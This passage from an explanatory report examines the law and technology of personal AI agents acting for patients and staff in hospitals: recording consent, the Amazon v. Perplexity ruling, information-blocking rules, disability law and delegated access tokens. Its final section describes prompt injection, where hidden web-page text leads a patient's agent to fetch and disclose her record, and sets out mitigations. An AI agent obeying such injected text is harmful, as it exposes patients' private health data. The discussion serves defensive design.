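| Can the other side get a copy? | Not under the Washington ruling | Only if the patient agrees or a court orders it |

The hospital has the better case on security, since the law requires it to protect its recording and many health systems delete the audio quickly. But if it bans the patient's agent and also withholds or deletes its own recording, she has to rely on her memory and the doctor's account, which gives her the better case on access. A hospital could reasonably ban patients' recorders if it offered them its own recording or transcript instead. Singh suggests that doctor and patient start by asking each other for permission to record. That would treat them equally but still leave out Mrs Hall, unless the doctor asked again at her bed.

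Hospitals also face lawsuits over how they obtain consent for their own recorders. Under CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026), California clinics should get explicit consent from everyone in the room, let people opt out without penalty and stop recording at once if someone withdraws consent. Verbal consent is enough under the guide, but a proposed class action in San Diego accuses Sharp HealthCare of recording patients without written consent, according to Sisson's *Does AI belong in the exam room?*.

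A second suit, *Washington v. Sutter Health*, began in April 2026 and also names MemorialCare, according to Paubox's *Sutter and MemorialCare face lawsuit over AI recording of patient visits*. Three patients allege that both health systems used an AI scribe from the company Abridge without proper consent. Feldesman's *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform* lists claims under California's recording and medical-privacy laws and the federal Wiretap Act. The federal claim looks harder to win because the doctor took part in the conversation and federal law requires only one party's consent. The patients would probably have to show that the recording was made in order to commit a crime or tort.

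These are allegations, but they show that a hospital can follow HIPAA and still face a claim under recording law. The law firm Alston & Bird makes this point and advises providers to check whether spouses and carers in the room know about the recording, but it doesn't mention roommates. If a scribe on the doctor's phone picks up Mrs Hall while the doctor is talking to her neighbour, the hospital has the same problem as the patient with the agent. Canadian regulators address this more directly. According to BLG (2026), a clinic in British Columbia must show that a reasonable person would consider it appropriate to collect such audio, including incidental information about third parties.

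### Meetings, courtrooms and glasses

In offices, the bystander is often a colleague or customer on a video call. In August 2025, Justin Brewer sued Otter.ai, which makes an AI notetaker, in a federal court in California. He had no Otter account, but alleges that the software recorded a call he was on without his consent and that the company used such recordings to train its models. If claims like his succeed, vendors will have to obtain consent from everyone in a meeting instead of leaving that to the customer. This would help Mrs Hall more than a rule for patients would, because the vendor could build the consent request into the agent.

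A US employer can't simply ban all recording by staff. The National Labor Relations Board enforces private-sector employees' right to act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union, and a recording may be their evidence of unsafe work. In 2015 the Board struck down rules at Whole Foods that forbade recording without a manager's approval. In 2017 it became more lenient toward employers and upheld a ban on cameras at Boeing. In *Stericycle* (2023) it returned to a stricter test. If an employee could reasonably read a rule as discouraging protected activity, the employer must show that the rule serves a legitimate and substantial interest that a narrower rule could not. Since the test has changed with the Board's membership, employers writing a rule need to check that *Stericycle* still applies.

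Hospitals have a stronger case than most employers for restricting recording. In 2011 the National Labor Relations Board accepted a ban on photography at Flagstaff Medical Center because it protected patients' privacy. A rule that keeps nurses' agents from listening where patients are present would probably survive even the stricter test, but a ban that also covered places like the break room, where staff might discuss staffing levels, might be struck down.

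Courts can go further than employers or hospitals. California's recording offence doesn't apply to proceedings open to the public, so courts there rely on their own authority to stop spectators from recording trials. In England and Wales, the Contempt of Court Act 1981 makes it contempt to use a sound recorder in court, or bring one in for that purpose, without permission. In March 2026, Philadelphia's courts banned smart glasses from their buildings because guards can hardly tell whether a pair is recording.

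A hospital could apply the Philadelphia rule to visitors, who can leave their smart glasses in a locker. The rule would be harder to apply to patients. A patient can put her phone in a drawer during Mrs Hall's ward round, but if her smart glasses have prescription lenses, she needs them to see the doctor and read the consent form.

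## Can an institution refuse a user's agent access to its systems?

Banning an agent's microphone from the ward doesn't stop the agent from logging in to the hospital's portal. The hospital may want to block the agent, ban it in the portal's terms of use or sue the company that makes it. No general law in the United States requires institutions to let AI agents into their computer systems, so a shop or law firm can usually block any agent it can recognise. A hospital has less freedom to do this because patients have a legal right to their records, and disability law can limit almost any institution's ability to refuse an agent.

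### Amazon's case against Perplexity

In the leading American case, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser whose built-in agent, the Assistant, can use a customer's Amazon account to find and buy things. Amazon alleged that the Assistant broke Amazon's terms of service and didn't identify itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

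Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Facebook users had voluntarily shared their logins with another company, which kept using them after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that this was unauthorised access even though the users had allowed it.

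On 9 March 2026 a district court decided that Amazon would probably win for the same reason. It granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring the Assistant from customers' accounts, but the Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity*. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy" and offered one: "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers itself, according to a report carried by Stockopedia.

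On 4 August the Ninth Circuit rejected that analogy and cancelled the injunction. It held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. In September it refused to reconsider.

### Whose computer made the request?

The ruling depends on the route the data took. When a user tells the Assistant to find a kettle, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers. A model there works out the next step and sends back an instruction, such as to click on a particular product. The browser carries it out, so Amazon receives the request from the user's computer and returns the next page there. The cycle repeats until the kettle is in the basket. Perplexity's servers receive pictures of Amazon's pages but never connect to Amazon.

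To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Its claim failed on the access requirement. The court read "access" as entering a computer system, and the statute applies to "whoever" does so, meaning a person or an organisation. The Assistant did not qualify because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Either the user or Perplexity therefore had to be the one accessing Amazon's system, and only the user's computer had communicated with it. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook without first going through a user's computer.

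California's law defines access more broadly, but the court thought liability under it also depends on who gained or caused the access, so that claim failed too. Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the judges either. They found its argument that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product weak and abstract, and its security concerns unconvincing.

The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's theory, ordinary people might have committed a crime by using an agent. But this protection is awkward because it rests on holding that users are the ones who access the site. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring the same claims against Perplexity's customers. The court didn't answer that question, though it noted that Amazon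 could still regulate customers' access through its terms of service.

### An agent that runs in the cloud

Cloud agents such as Muse and Dots send their requests to the hospital's portal from the provider's data centre, not through the user's computer.

| Where the agent runs | Whose computer contacts the portal | How the ruling applies |
|---|---|---|
| In a browser on the user's computer, with the model elsewhere (Comet) | The user's | Directly, if the facts are similar |
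| Entirely on the user's own computer (some OpenClaw set-ups) | The user's | Probably the same result, since the provider is even less involved |
| On the provider's cloud computer (Muse, Dots) | The provider's | Undecided, and closer to *Power Ventures* |
| Partly on each (Claude Cowork) | Either, depending on the task | Undecided, and the answer might differ between tasks |

The court stressed that "Perplexity itself does not directly communicate with Amazon's servers", and indicated that the result could be different if the company did so or had more control. A hospital could therefore tell the provider of a cloud agent in writing to stay out of the portal, and rely on *Power Ventures* if the provider continued.

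Meta, as the provider, could reasonably reply that each virtual machine is the user's computer in another location. Goldman teaches this problem with the Cablevision case, in which a cable company stored television programmes for its customers on its own machines. The court held that the customer who pressed the record button made the copy, even though the company owned the equipment. Meta's argument would be stronger when a patient asks for today's blood result than when the agent decides by itself to check the portal at 3 a.m. The Ninth Circuit described the Assistant as unable to "operate wholly independently", in the opinion as quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). That description is harder to apply to an agent that works for weeks while its user is away.

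Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects the ruling to encourage companies to build agents that work through users' own browsers and devices. Hospitals would find these agents harder to detect, because an agent's request from a patient's phone looks much like the patient's own, while a request from a data centre comes from an unusual address.

Even a hospital with the better legal argument might struggle to sue under the CFAA. One agent reading one patient's results would hardly cause the $5,000 of loss that such a suit usually requires, so the hospital would probably have to add up what it spent investigating many agents.

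The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is also of limited use against employees. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to search a database he was entitled to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the information wasn't off limits to him. A nurse is likewise entitled to open her work mailbox. If she opens it through a forbidden agent, *Van Buren* makes it difficult to treat the breach of policy as hacking, and the hospital's remedy is to discipline her.

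The Ninth Circuit's decision binds federal courts only in its own region. It also came at an early stage and judged who was likely to win on the evidence so far. The judges wrote that they were not creating a legal regime for AI agents and had not decided whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as in tort. The ruling does not give agents a right of access, so Amazon can still try to detect and block the Assistant, but it has lost one way of suing Perplexity.

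### Banning agents in the terms of use

The hospital could instead rely on contract, using the portal's terms to prohibit patients from sharing their passwords or letting software use their accounts. If the patient validly accepted those terms and then connected her agent, she would be in breach regardless of whose computer sent the request.

The ban is hard to enforce. The vendor hasn't accepted the portal's terms, so the hospital would have to sue it for something other than breach of contract, such as deliberately inducing patients to break their contracts. The hospital could sue the patient, but it would have trouble proving that her agent had caused any loss, and few hospitals would want the publicity. The more practical sanction is to close her account, but that also stops her from reading her own results.

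Goldman sees a difficult choice here. If a website's terms could make any visit unlawful, people would have to study those terms before doing ordinary things online. But Amazon had said clearly that it didn't want these agents. Server owners also need some power to refuse visitors to fend off attacks, though Goldman expects them to claim more power than they need.

An employer is in a stronger position to refuse access because it can discipline staff who break a ban on agents. A hospital can also cite its HIPAA duties when it refuses a nurse's agent.

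### Information blocking

US law treats a hospital differently from a shop because the data in the hospital's portal is about the patient. ONC, an office in the US health department, writes the rules on information blocking. Its *Information Blocking Bootcamp 101* (2026) defines information blocking as a practice that is likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless another law requires the practice or an exception covers it.

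The rules bind healthcare providers, developers of certified health software, and the networks and exchanges that pass records between organisations. They don't bind ordinary employers, courts or the makers of personal agents. A developer or exchange is liable if it knows, or should know, that a practice is likely to interfere, while a provider must know both that the practice is likely to interfere and that it is unreasonable.

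Developers and exchanges risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Information Blocking*. Providers face "disincentives", mostly through Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. A hospital can lose three quarters of its annual increase in Medicare payment rates. The company that supplies a portal may therefore have more reason than the hospital to avoid a general block on agents.

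In an answer dated 19 December 2025, ONC's *FAQ Topics* (2025) states that interfering with access by automation technologies, including "agentic artificial intelligence", could implicate these rules, because the definition does not depend on how somebody seeks the information. The outcome still depends on the exceptions and the facts of each case, and a court might disagree with the FAQ because it is guidance. Still, a hospital that blocks every agent after reading this answer will find it harder to argue that it didn't know the practice might be unreasonable.

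Banning agents in the portal's terms may raise the same problem as blocking them technically. The Sequoia Project, which works on health record exchange, notes that contract terms can amount to information blocking even if nobody has made a request. A clause that helps a shop keep agents out could therefore count against a hospital.

The rules apply when the patient's agent reads a blood result. They apply less clearly when it books a scan or messages the ward about the antibiotic, and they give it no right to listen to the doctors.

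### When a hospital may still say no

Several exceptions matter here, and a hospital must meet the detailed conditions of the one it relies on.

The privacy exception lets a hospital withhold information when a legal precondition is missing, such as proof that the person asking has the patient's authority. It also covers some requests that HIPAA allows a hospital to refuse, such as those for psychotherapy notes, and lets the hospital respect a patient's wish not to share information. If an agent writes to the records office claiming to act for a patient, the office could use this exception to refuse the request until she confirms the claim. An agent that logs in with her password presents a different problem, because the portal has already accepted the login as hers.

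Many hospitals would prefer to rely on the security exception. To qualify, a refusal must directly relate to protecting the information, address a specific security risk and be applied consistently without discrimination. If the hospital acts under a written policy, that policy must respond to risks it has identified and assessed. Without one, the hospital must show from the facts of the case that the refusal was necessary and that no reasonable alternative would have interfered less with access.

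If one agent requests the same page 200 times a minute and slows the portal for everyone, a limit on the request rate would fit the exception well, particularly if it applied to people and software alike. A ban on all AI agents fits less well because it also blocks careful ones. A hospital that bans patients' agents but gives its own assistant the same access would also have to explain why it treats them differently.

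Prompt injection is harder to classify because it mainly endangers the patient's own information, on her side of the connection. When ONC introduced the rules in 2020, it said that a hospital may warn a patient about an app but may not prevent her from choosing it because of those risks. The hospital has a better argument if a hijacked agent could use the portal to attack other accounts or send harmful files to staff. It can also reasonably object to a vendor storing patients' passwords, but it would have to consider safer ways of giving the patient access before blocking her.

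Under the infeasibility exception, a hospital may refuse a request it cannot reasonably meet. The grounds include events outside its control and being unable to separate information it may share from information it must withhold. It generally has to explain a refusal in writing within ten business days. The exception would help a small clinic asked to build a special connection for an unfamiliar agent, but it would give little help to a hospital whose portal the agent can already use, because that hospital wouldn't have to build anything.

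Under one condition of the exception, the hospital can refuse requests from most outsiders to change records without having to show that each request is impractical. This matters because an agent that misreads an old letter could enter a false allergy or remove a real one.

The manner exception may be the most useful, since it lets a hospital fulfill a request in a different way when it can't technically do so in the way requested or can't agree on terms. A hospital might stop agents from logging in with patients' passwords and direct them to a patient-portal connector that gives them a separate, limited permission. That would be easier to defend than refusing access without offering an alternative, provided the patient can get the same information.

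### The rule that left agents out

ONC's draft HTI-5 rule of December 2025 would have written the point about agents into the regulations by defining "access" and "use" to cover automated means, "including, without limitation, autonomous AI systems", as quoted in Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

The draft would also have narrowed the grounds for refusal. According to the fact sheet *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC wanted to remove the condition about changing records, remove or revise the condition that applies when the parties have exhausted the alternatives under the manner exception, and deny protection to unfair contract terms or prices above the market rate. ONC suspected that software companies were using the exceptions to keep competitors away from data that patients and doctors wanted to share.

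ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the rule cut 14 of the 60 requirements for certifying health software, instead of the 34 proposed in the draft, and postponed the decisions on information blocking. The definitions therefore still don't mention AI. The FAQ remains ONC's answer, and the exceptions keep their existing scope.

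The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that make electronic health record software, welcomed the delay and said ONC had taken its concerns seriously. Its members had a strong commercial interest in keeping the condition about changing records. Without it, they would have had less power to stop outside software from writing to a patient's file, and they might have had to negotiate over connections they now decline. There is also a safety argument for letting them refuse. If an agent deletes an allergy, the next doctor will see the altered record and may never know that software changed it.

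Supporters of stricter rules start with how hard it is for patients to get their own information. Kristen Valdes, who runs the health-data company b.well, described using more than 40 portals for her daughter, who has a rare disease and sees specialists in several states. Many of the portals ran the same software but required separate accounts. Valdes said her daughter was once in danger because the systems had not shared a warning about an unsuitable treatment. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) reports her account but includes no clinical records that others could check. Her company also stands to gain from easier access to data. Still, an agent that collected and compared the records from these portals would do work that parents like Valdes now do themselves.

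Both sides can be right about different requests. Reading a result carries much less risk to the record than changing one, so ONC could include agents in the definition of access and still let hospitals refuse most attempts to edit. The draft clarified the definition but also reduced the grounds for refusal, and developers who could accept the clearer definition had reason to oppose the reduced grounds.

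### A right to a copy, but not to a login

HIPAA gives patients a separate right to obtain their records, and HHS strengthened it in November 2026. The new rule recognises that a patient may receive electronic information through a personal health app when the hospital can readily produce it in that form. It also cuts the time limit for answering requests from 30 days to 15, with one possible 30-day extension, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026). The rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, and hospitals generally have another 180 days to comply.

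This rule defines a personal health app as one that the consumer directs and that is not managed by a healthcare organisation or its contractor. An agent built to collect a patient's records seems to fit this definition, but it is less certain that a general agent such as Muse, which also books restaurants, does.

Either way, the right is to receive the information, so a hospital can comply by sending the blood result to the app without letting an agent move around the portal under the patient's name. This addresses part of the hospital's concern about password sharing, but a 15-day deadline is little use to a patient who wants to check an antibiotic before the evening dose.

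### When the agent is a disability aid

A refusal that merely inconveniences one patient could exclude another from decisions about her own treatment. A blind patient may rely on her agent to read her the portal and the consent forms, and a patient with a brain injury may need an agent to remind her what the doctors said an hour ago.

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires hospitals to make reasonable changes to their policies when a disabled person needs them, and to communicate with disabled patients as effectively as with others. Similar duties apply to organisations that receive federal money, as nearly all hospitals do. No federal guidance or reported decision seems to apply these duties to a user-controlled AI agent, so what follows relies on how they apply to older aids.

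The patient would have to show that what the agent does is connected to her disability. She needn't show that it is the best product available, but preferring it to the portal's own search box wouldn't be enough. The hospital could then offer something else that works, such as a screen reader or a member of staff to read the forms aloud. But public hospitals, and those that take federal money, must give primary consideration to the communication aid the patient asks for. They can use a different one if it is equally effective, and they don't have to provide an aid that would impose an undue burden.

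Even if the agent is the only aid that works, the hospital can refuse a change that would fundamentally alter its services. In *PGA Tour v. Martin* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that the organisers had to let a professional golfer use a cart, because his leg condition made walking the course painful and dangerous and walking wasn't essential to the game. By analogy, typing one's own password is hardly essential to hospital care, but keeping other patients' information confidential may be. The hospital would therefore have a much better case against an agent that records Mrs Hall than against one that reads its user's own test results.

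A hospital can also refuse an aid that poses a direct threat, meaning a significant risk to other people's health or safety that reasonable changes can't remove. It has to judge each case on objective evidence of how likely and how serious the harm is. Proof that an agent had been altering infusion-pump settings would meet this test, but a general fear of AI wouldn't. A leaked diagnosis is harder to classify as a direct threat because the harm is mainly to privacy, so the hospital would do better to argue fundamental alteration.

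Courts have dealt with a similar dispute over service dogs. Federal guidance generally allows them in patients' rooms but lets hospitals keep them out of places such as operating theatres and burns units, where they could compromise a sterile environment. In *Tamara v. El Camino Hospital* (2013), a Californian hospital barred service dogs from its psychiatric ward. A federal judge ordered it to stop applying the ban to the patient who sued, because the hospital hadn't assessed the case individually. In *Roe v. Providence Health System–Oregon* (2009), the hospital won with evidence of how the dog in question affected staff and other patients.

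An AI agent isn't legally a service animal, and unlike a dog, it can send conversations to a data centre. But the service-animal cases suggest that a hospital should assess the particular agent and the place where the patient wants to use it. The hospital might let her use the agent with her portal account and during her own ward round, but require her to switch off its microphone during another patient's.

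An even closer parallel is a rule for colleges in federal disability regulations dating from the 1970s, which says they may not apply a ban on tape recorders in classrooms if it limits disabled students' participation. Lecturers worried about losing control of their material, and the official commentary suggested that students could sign an agreement not to release the recordings. A hospital could similarly let a patient use an agent on condition that the agent shares nothing about other people, although the hospital would have little means of checking.

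Employers have more choice. They must provide a reasonable accommodation for a disabled employee unless this causes undue hardship, but they can choose between effective accommodations. If a nurse with dyslexia relies on a personal agent to summarise her email, the hospital can give her an approved tool that does the same job and refuse her personal agent access. Refusing without offering an alternative would be risky.

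### Grounds for refusal compared

| Ground for refusal | Legal basis | Weak points |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's provider is trespassing on the system | CFAA and state computer-crime laws | In the Ninth Circuit, the user is the one who gains access if requests pass through the user's computer; the position of cloud agents is undecided; the institution must show $5,000 of loss |
| The user broke the terms of use | Contract | The provider is not a party; losses are hard to prove; a hospital's ban may itself be information blocking |
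| The employee broke workplace policy | Employment contract, and HIPAA where patients' data is involved | The agent is hard to detect; a disabled employee may need an effective alternative |
| The agent has not shown the patient's authority | Privacy exception to information blocking | A shared password makes the request look like the patient's own |
| The agent endangers the system | Security exception | The hospital needs a specific risk and a consistent, tailored response, which a ban on all agents probably isn't |
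| The hospital can't reasonably meet the request | Infeasibility exception | Hard to argue when the agent can already use the portal; the hospital must usually give written reasons within ten business days |
| The agent should use another route | Manner exception | The alternative has to work, and ONC may still narrow the exception |
| Admitting the aid would change the nature of the service | Fundamental alteration under disability law | Stronger for recording other patients than for reading the user's own records |
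| The aid would put others at risk | Direct threat under disability law | Requires evidence about the particular agent, and may not cover a loss of privacy alone |

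## How can an access system recognise and limit an agent acting for someone else?

A hospital that can't lawfully refuse a patient's agent, or doesn't want to, can give the agent its own access, narrower than the patient's. The portal then has to identify the agent, the person it acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. Most of the technology for this is older than AI agents. For example, a calendar app can read a traveller's bookings from an airline without her airline password, because a set of standards called OAuth 2.0 lets her give the app limited permission.

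### Who is asking, and what may they do?

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation decides what that person or program may do. The portal authenticates the patient when she enters her password, and its authorisation rules then let her see her own blood results but not Mrs Hall's. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds auditability, which means that everyone involved can verify that nobody has altered the identities and permissions in use.

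Under the principle of least privilege, an institution gives each person or program only the access its task requires. Under zero trust, it also checks every request, even from someone who has already signed in. A portal that did both could, for example, let an agent read only blood results and check that permission each time the agent asked for another page.

Agents make least privilege harder to apply because nobody knows in advance what information they will need. An agent asked to find out why the doctors changed an antibiotic might need a lab result, the allergy list or an old letter. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, lists this as an open question. The hospital could start the agent with very little access and have the patient approve each addition, but *Back to the Future*, a NIST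 blog post from August 2026, warns of consent fatigue. Attackers already exploit it by sending people one login request after another until they approve one without looking.

### Lending a password or delegating authority

*RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines an OAuth extension for cases in which one party acts for another. It distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If an agent impersonates the patient, the portal cannot tell the two apart. If she delegates to it, the agent keeps its own identity and the portal can identify it as her representative.

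Credential sharing is an extreme form of impersonation. Under the standard, even an impersonator's permission can be limited to certain actions or to a period such as an hour, whereas a password opens the whole account until somebody changes it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that agents often work this way today, operating a website through a browser as if they were the user. NIST considers the resulting loss of accountability especially serious for health information, because a hospital may later have to prove who obtained it.

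### What a delegated token contains

A token is a small digital record that software presents with its requests in place of a password. The server that issues it usually signs it cryptographically, so the portal can detect any change. Under RFC 8693, the patient's agent could get a token in four steps:

1. The patient signs in to the hospital's authorisation server, which gives the agent a first token that represents her.
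2. The agent sends this to the server with a second token that represents the agent itself. It also states which system it wants to use and what it wants to do there.
3. The server checks both tokens, applies the hospital's policy and issues a new token that names both the patient and the agent.
4. The agent presents the new token to the portal with every request.

| Part of the token | Name in the standard | Content for the bedside agent |
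|---|---|---|
| Issuer | iss | The hospital's authorisation server |
| User | sub | The patient |
| Agent | act | An identifier for her agent |
| System | aud | The patient portal |
| Scope | scope | Read results, message staff |
| Expiry | exp | One hour after issue |

A token doesn't show whether it has been revoked, or cancelled early, so a portal that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a cancelled token until it expires. If a patient withdraws her permission at noon, an agent with a one-hour token issued at 11:55 could keep reading her records until 12:55. The hospital can close this gap by having the portal check with the authorisation server each time that the token is still valid, or narrow it by issuing tokens that last a minute, but both options increase traffic. Jones and colleagues point out that cancelling the first token doesn't automatically cancel one that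 the agent received in exchange for it, so the hospital has to build that link itself.

An agent may also pass part of its job to another agent. The token can then list the whole chain, starting with the current agent. But the standard requires the portal to base its decision only on the current agent and the token's main fields; earlier agents are listed for information. If an agent the hospital distrusts hands its request to one the hospital accepts, the log will contain both names, but the portal may not refuse the request because of the distrusted agent.

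Thieves can steal tokens as well as passwords. NIST explains that anyone who obtains an ordinary "bearer" token can use it. A newer method ties the token to a secret key held by the agent's machine, so a copy won't work on another machine. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

### How patients already connect health apps

Hospitals have a version of this for ordinary apps. FHIR is a standard format for exchanging health records, and SMART on FHIR uses OAuth to control which apps can read them. For example, the permission "patient/Observation.rs" lets an app read and search a single patient's observations, including lab results, but not change them.

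Epic's *Patient Authentication* describes how patients connect an app to their records at hospitals that use software from Epic, the company behind the MyChart portal. The patient chooses her hospital in the app, which sends her to the hospital's login page, so the app never receives her password. If she also manages a relative's account, she chooses which account to connect. She may then see the developer's answers to questions about funding, data sharing and deletion, although some developers leave these blank. Some hospitals also let her withhold categories of data, such as allergies, and decide how long the app keeps its access. She can cancel the connection later from a page that lists her linked apps.

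An AI agent could use this route to check a blood result. The route gives a patient most of the read access she needs, but Epic describes only apps that retrieve data, not apps that message the ward or request a prescription. The app may also be able to read information added after she connects it. If she gives it a year's access on Monday, it may be able to read a biopsy result on Thursday that she did not know was coming.

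SMART on FHIR also identifies the app, but not necessarily the agent. The hospital may learn which app and which patient are involved, but not whether the patient pressed a button or the software acted on its own.

### Adding the agent's identity

South and colleagues propose a design that uses three tokens to fill this gap. They want a hospital or other outside party to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action.

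A hospital can use three tokens to recognise and limit an agent acting for a patient. The first is the token that ordinary login systems use to identify a person. The second identifies the agent and can include its capabilities and limitations. The third, the delegation token, states what the agent may do. The patient signs it, and it refers to the other two, for example by including a digital fingerprint of each, so nobody can attach her permission to a different agent. It should also include an expiry time or an address where the hospital can check whether she has revoked it.

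With RFC 8693, the authorisation server confirms the delegation. Here the patient's own signature confirms it, which is better evidence that she agreed. However, the vendor's app would probably sign for her when she tapped a button, so the signature proves little if the screen explained the permission badly.

Describing an agent's limitations to an access system can matter for patient care. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's text-only agent signs in to a telemedicine portal as the doctor. The portal gives it every record, including a specialist's video assessment that it can't process. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text, and the doctor overlooks a standard note saying that the agent didn't use all the information. If the portal had received a description of this limitation, it could have prompted the doctor to watch the video.

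The patient also needs a practical way to set her agent's scope. She might tell it, "You can read my blood results but not my psychiatric letters." A language model would turn this into a formal rule, she would check it, and the portal would enforce it without relying on the model. South and colleagues recommend basing such rules on resources, such as lab results, because software can list and block them reliably, whereas a task such as "find out why my antibiotic changed" is much harder to define. They leave testing the translation from plain language to formal rules for later work, and it could miss what the patient meant. For example, a rule that blocks letters from the psychiatry department would still let through a surgeon's letter that mentions her depression.

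### A rule with four conditions

A simple rule, given here as an illustration, combines the patient's wishes with the hospital's:

permitted actions = what the user may do ∩ what the user delegated ∩ what the institution allows agents ∩ what the present setting allows

The symbol ∩ means that an action is allowed only if it is on every list. Either the patient or the hospital can therefore remove actions from the result, but neither can add any alone.

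Suppose the patient on the ward may do all five things below on the portal. She withholds her notes from the agent because they include the psychiatric letters. The hospital doesn't accept payments from agents. It also blocks refill requests for inpatients, since the ward supplies their drugs and a second supply could lead to a double dose.

| Portal action | May the user do it? | Has she delegated it? | Does the hospital allow agents to do it? | Does the present setting allow it? | Result |
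|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permitted |
| Read notes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Message staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permitted |
| Request a refill | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Pay a bill | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |

While the patient is in hospital, her agent can read her results and message staff. When she goes home, the setting changes and the agent can also request refills. Her brother has an account that lets him see her results and pay her bills but nothing else. If he delegates everything to his own agent, that agent can only read her results, because it can't do more than he can and the hospital refuses payments from agents.

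The token shows the portal what the patient delegated, and the hospital's own systems supply the other three lists. The token also identifies the agent, so the nurse's screen could label the message about the antibiotic as coming from software.

A patient can share access to her own record, but an employee such as a nurse has access to patients' records only because the hospital gave it to her for her work, so she can't delegate any of it to a personal agent unless the hospital agrees.

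Like ordinary permissions, the rule can permit harmful combinations of individually allowed actions, and an agent with permission to message staff can still send an inaccurate message. The hospital also doesn't have full control over the third list, because removing "read results" from it could amount to information blocking.

### A connector that uses the patient's whole account

A connector for OpenClaw, the personal agent that several firms banned early in 2026, works without any of this. According to the developer's description, reproduced in Pkg Stats' *openclaw-mychart*, the connector gives the agent access to MyChart through the patient's own account and offers more than 35 tools. The source code is public, but the licence requires permission for anything other than personal or educational use.

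The tools named in the description let the agent read prescriptions, lab and imaging results, visit notes, diagnoses, allergies, vaccinations, bills and the patient's messages. The agent can also send messages to staff and request refills. These tools cover four of the five actions in the worked example, including two that the rule would have refused. The billing tools are described only as showing statements and balances, but the account itself may well allow payment.

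The portal can apply only the first list and any restrictions that cover everyone, such as the block on refills for inpatients. It can't apply the hospital's rules for agents because it doesn't detect the agent. The patient may have told the agent to stay out of her notes, but the portal doesn't enforce that instruction.

The hospital also loses information it would need after a mistake. OpenAI recommends that companies be able to answer four questions about every access request from an agent. The table applies them to the portal's log.

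| Question | What the log shows with a shared login | What the log can show with a delegated token |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what is acting? | The patient, even when it was the agent | The agent |
| On whose behalf? | Nothing beyond the patient's own name | The patient |
| For what purpose and within what bounds? | Nothing | The scope and expiry, and the purpose if the token includes it |
| How can someone verify this later? | Only by asking the patient or examining her computer | By checking the signed token |

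If the agent sends a false report that the patient has no rash, the log attributes it to her. The hospital also can't cut off the agent without suspending her account or asking her to change the password.

The connector's one real advantage is that it runs on the user's own machine and, according to its developer, the login details never leave it, so no vendor holds a store of patients' passwords. The medical information may still leave the machine, because OpenClaw often uses a language model on someone else's servers. A home computer isn't necessarily safer, as the exposed OpenClaw control panels showed.

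A patient might install the agent because a single setup lets it get messages, refills and records. NIST concludes that credential sharing will continue to spread unless the "secure path" is also the "easy path" for consumers.

### The confused deputy

A delegated token makes an agent identifiable and limits its access, but someone else may still manipulate the agent. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler recorded usage statistics in the folder that held the company's billing file, so it had permission to write there. Users could also tell it where to save its debugging output. One user, who had no right to change the billing file, gave that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the company's bills. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy", a program that someone else leads to misuse its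 legitimate authority.

Prompt injection can turn an AI agent into a confused deputy. When hidden text on a web page leads the patient's agent to request her record, the user, agent, scope and expiry on its token are all correct, so the portal releases the record. Checking the agent's identity more carefully wouldn't help, because the token already identifies it correctly.

Narrow permissions limit the damage. An agent that can read only blood results can't hand over psychiatric letters, even if it follows instructions on the web page. OpenAI suggests going further and issuing short-lived credentials for a single task, so the agent would need new permission for anything unrelated to the antibiotic. It also recommends never letting outside text alone authorise a sensitive action. Requiring approval before the agent sends anything is weaker protection than it seems, because the agent has already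 read the sensitive material by then and may disclose it by another route.

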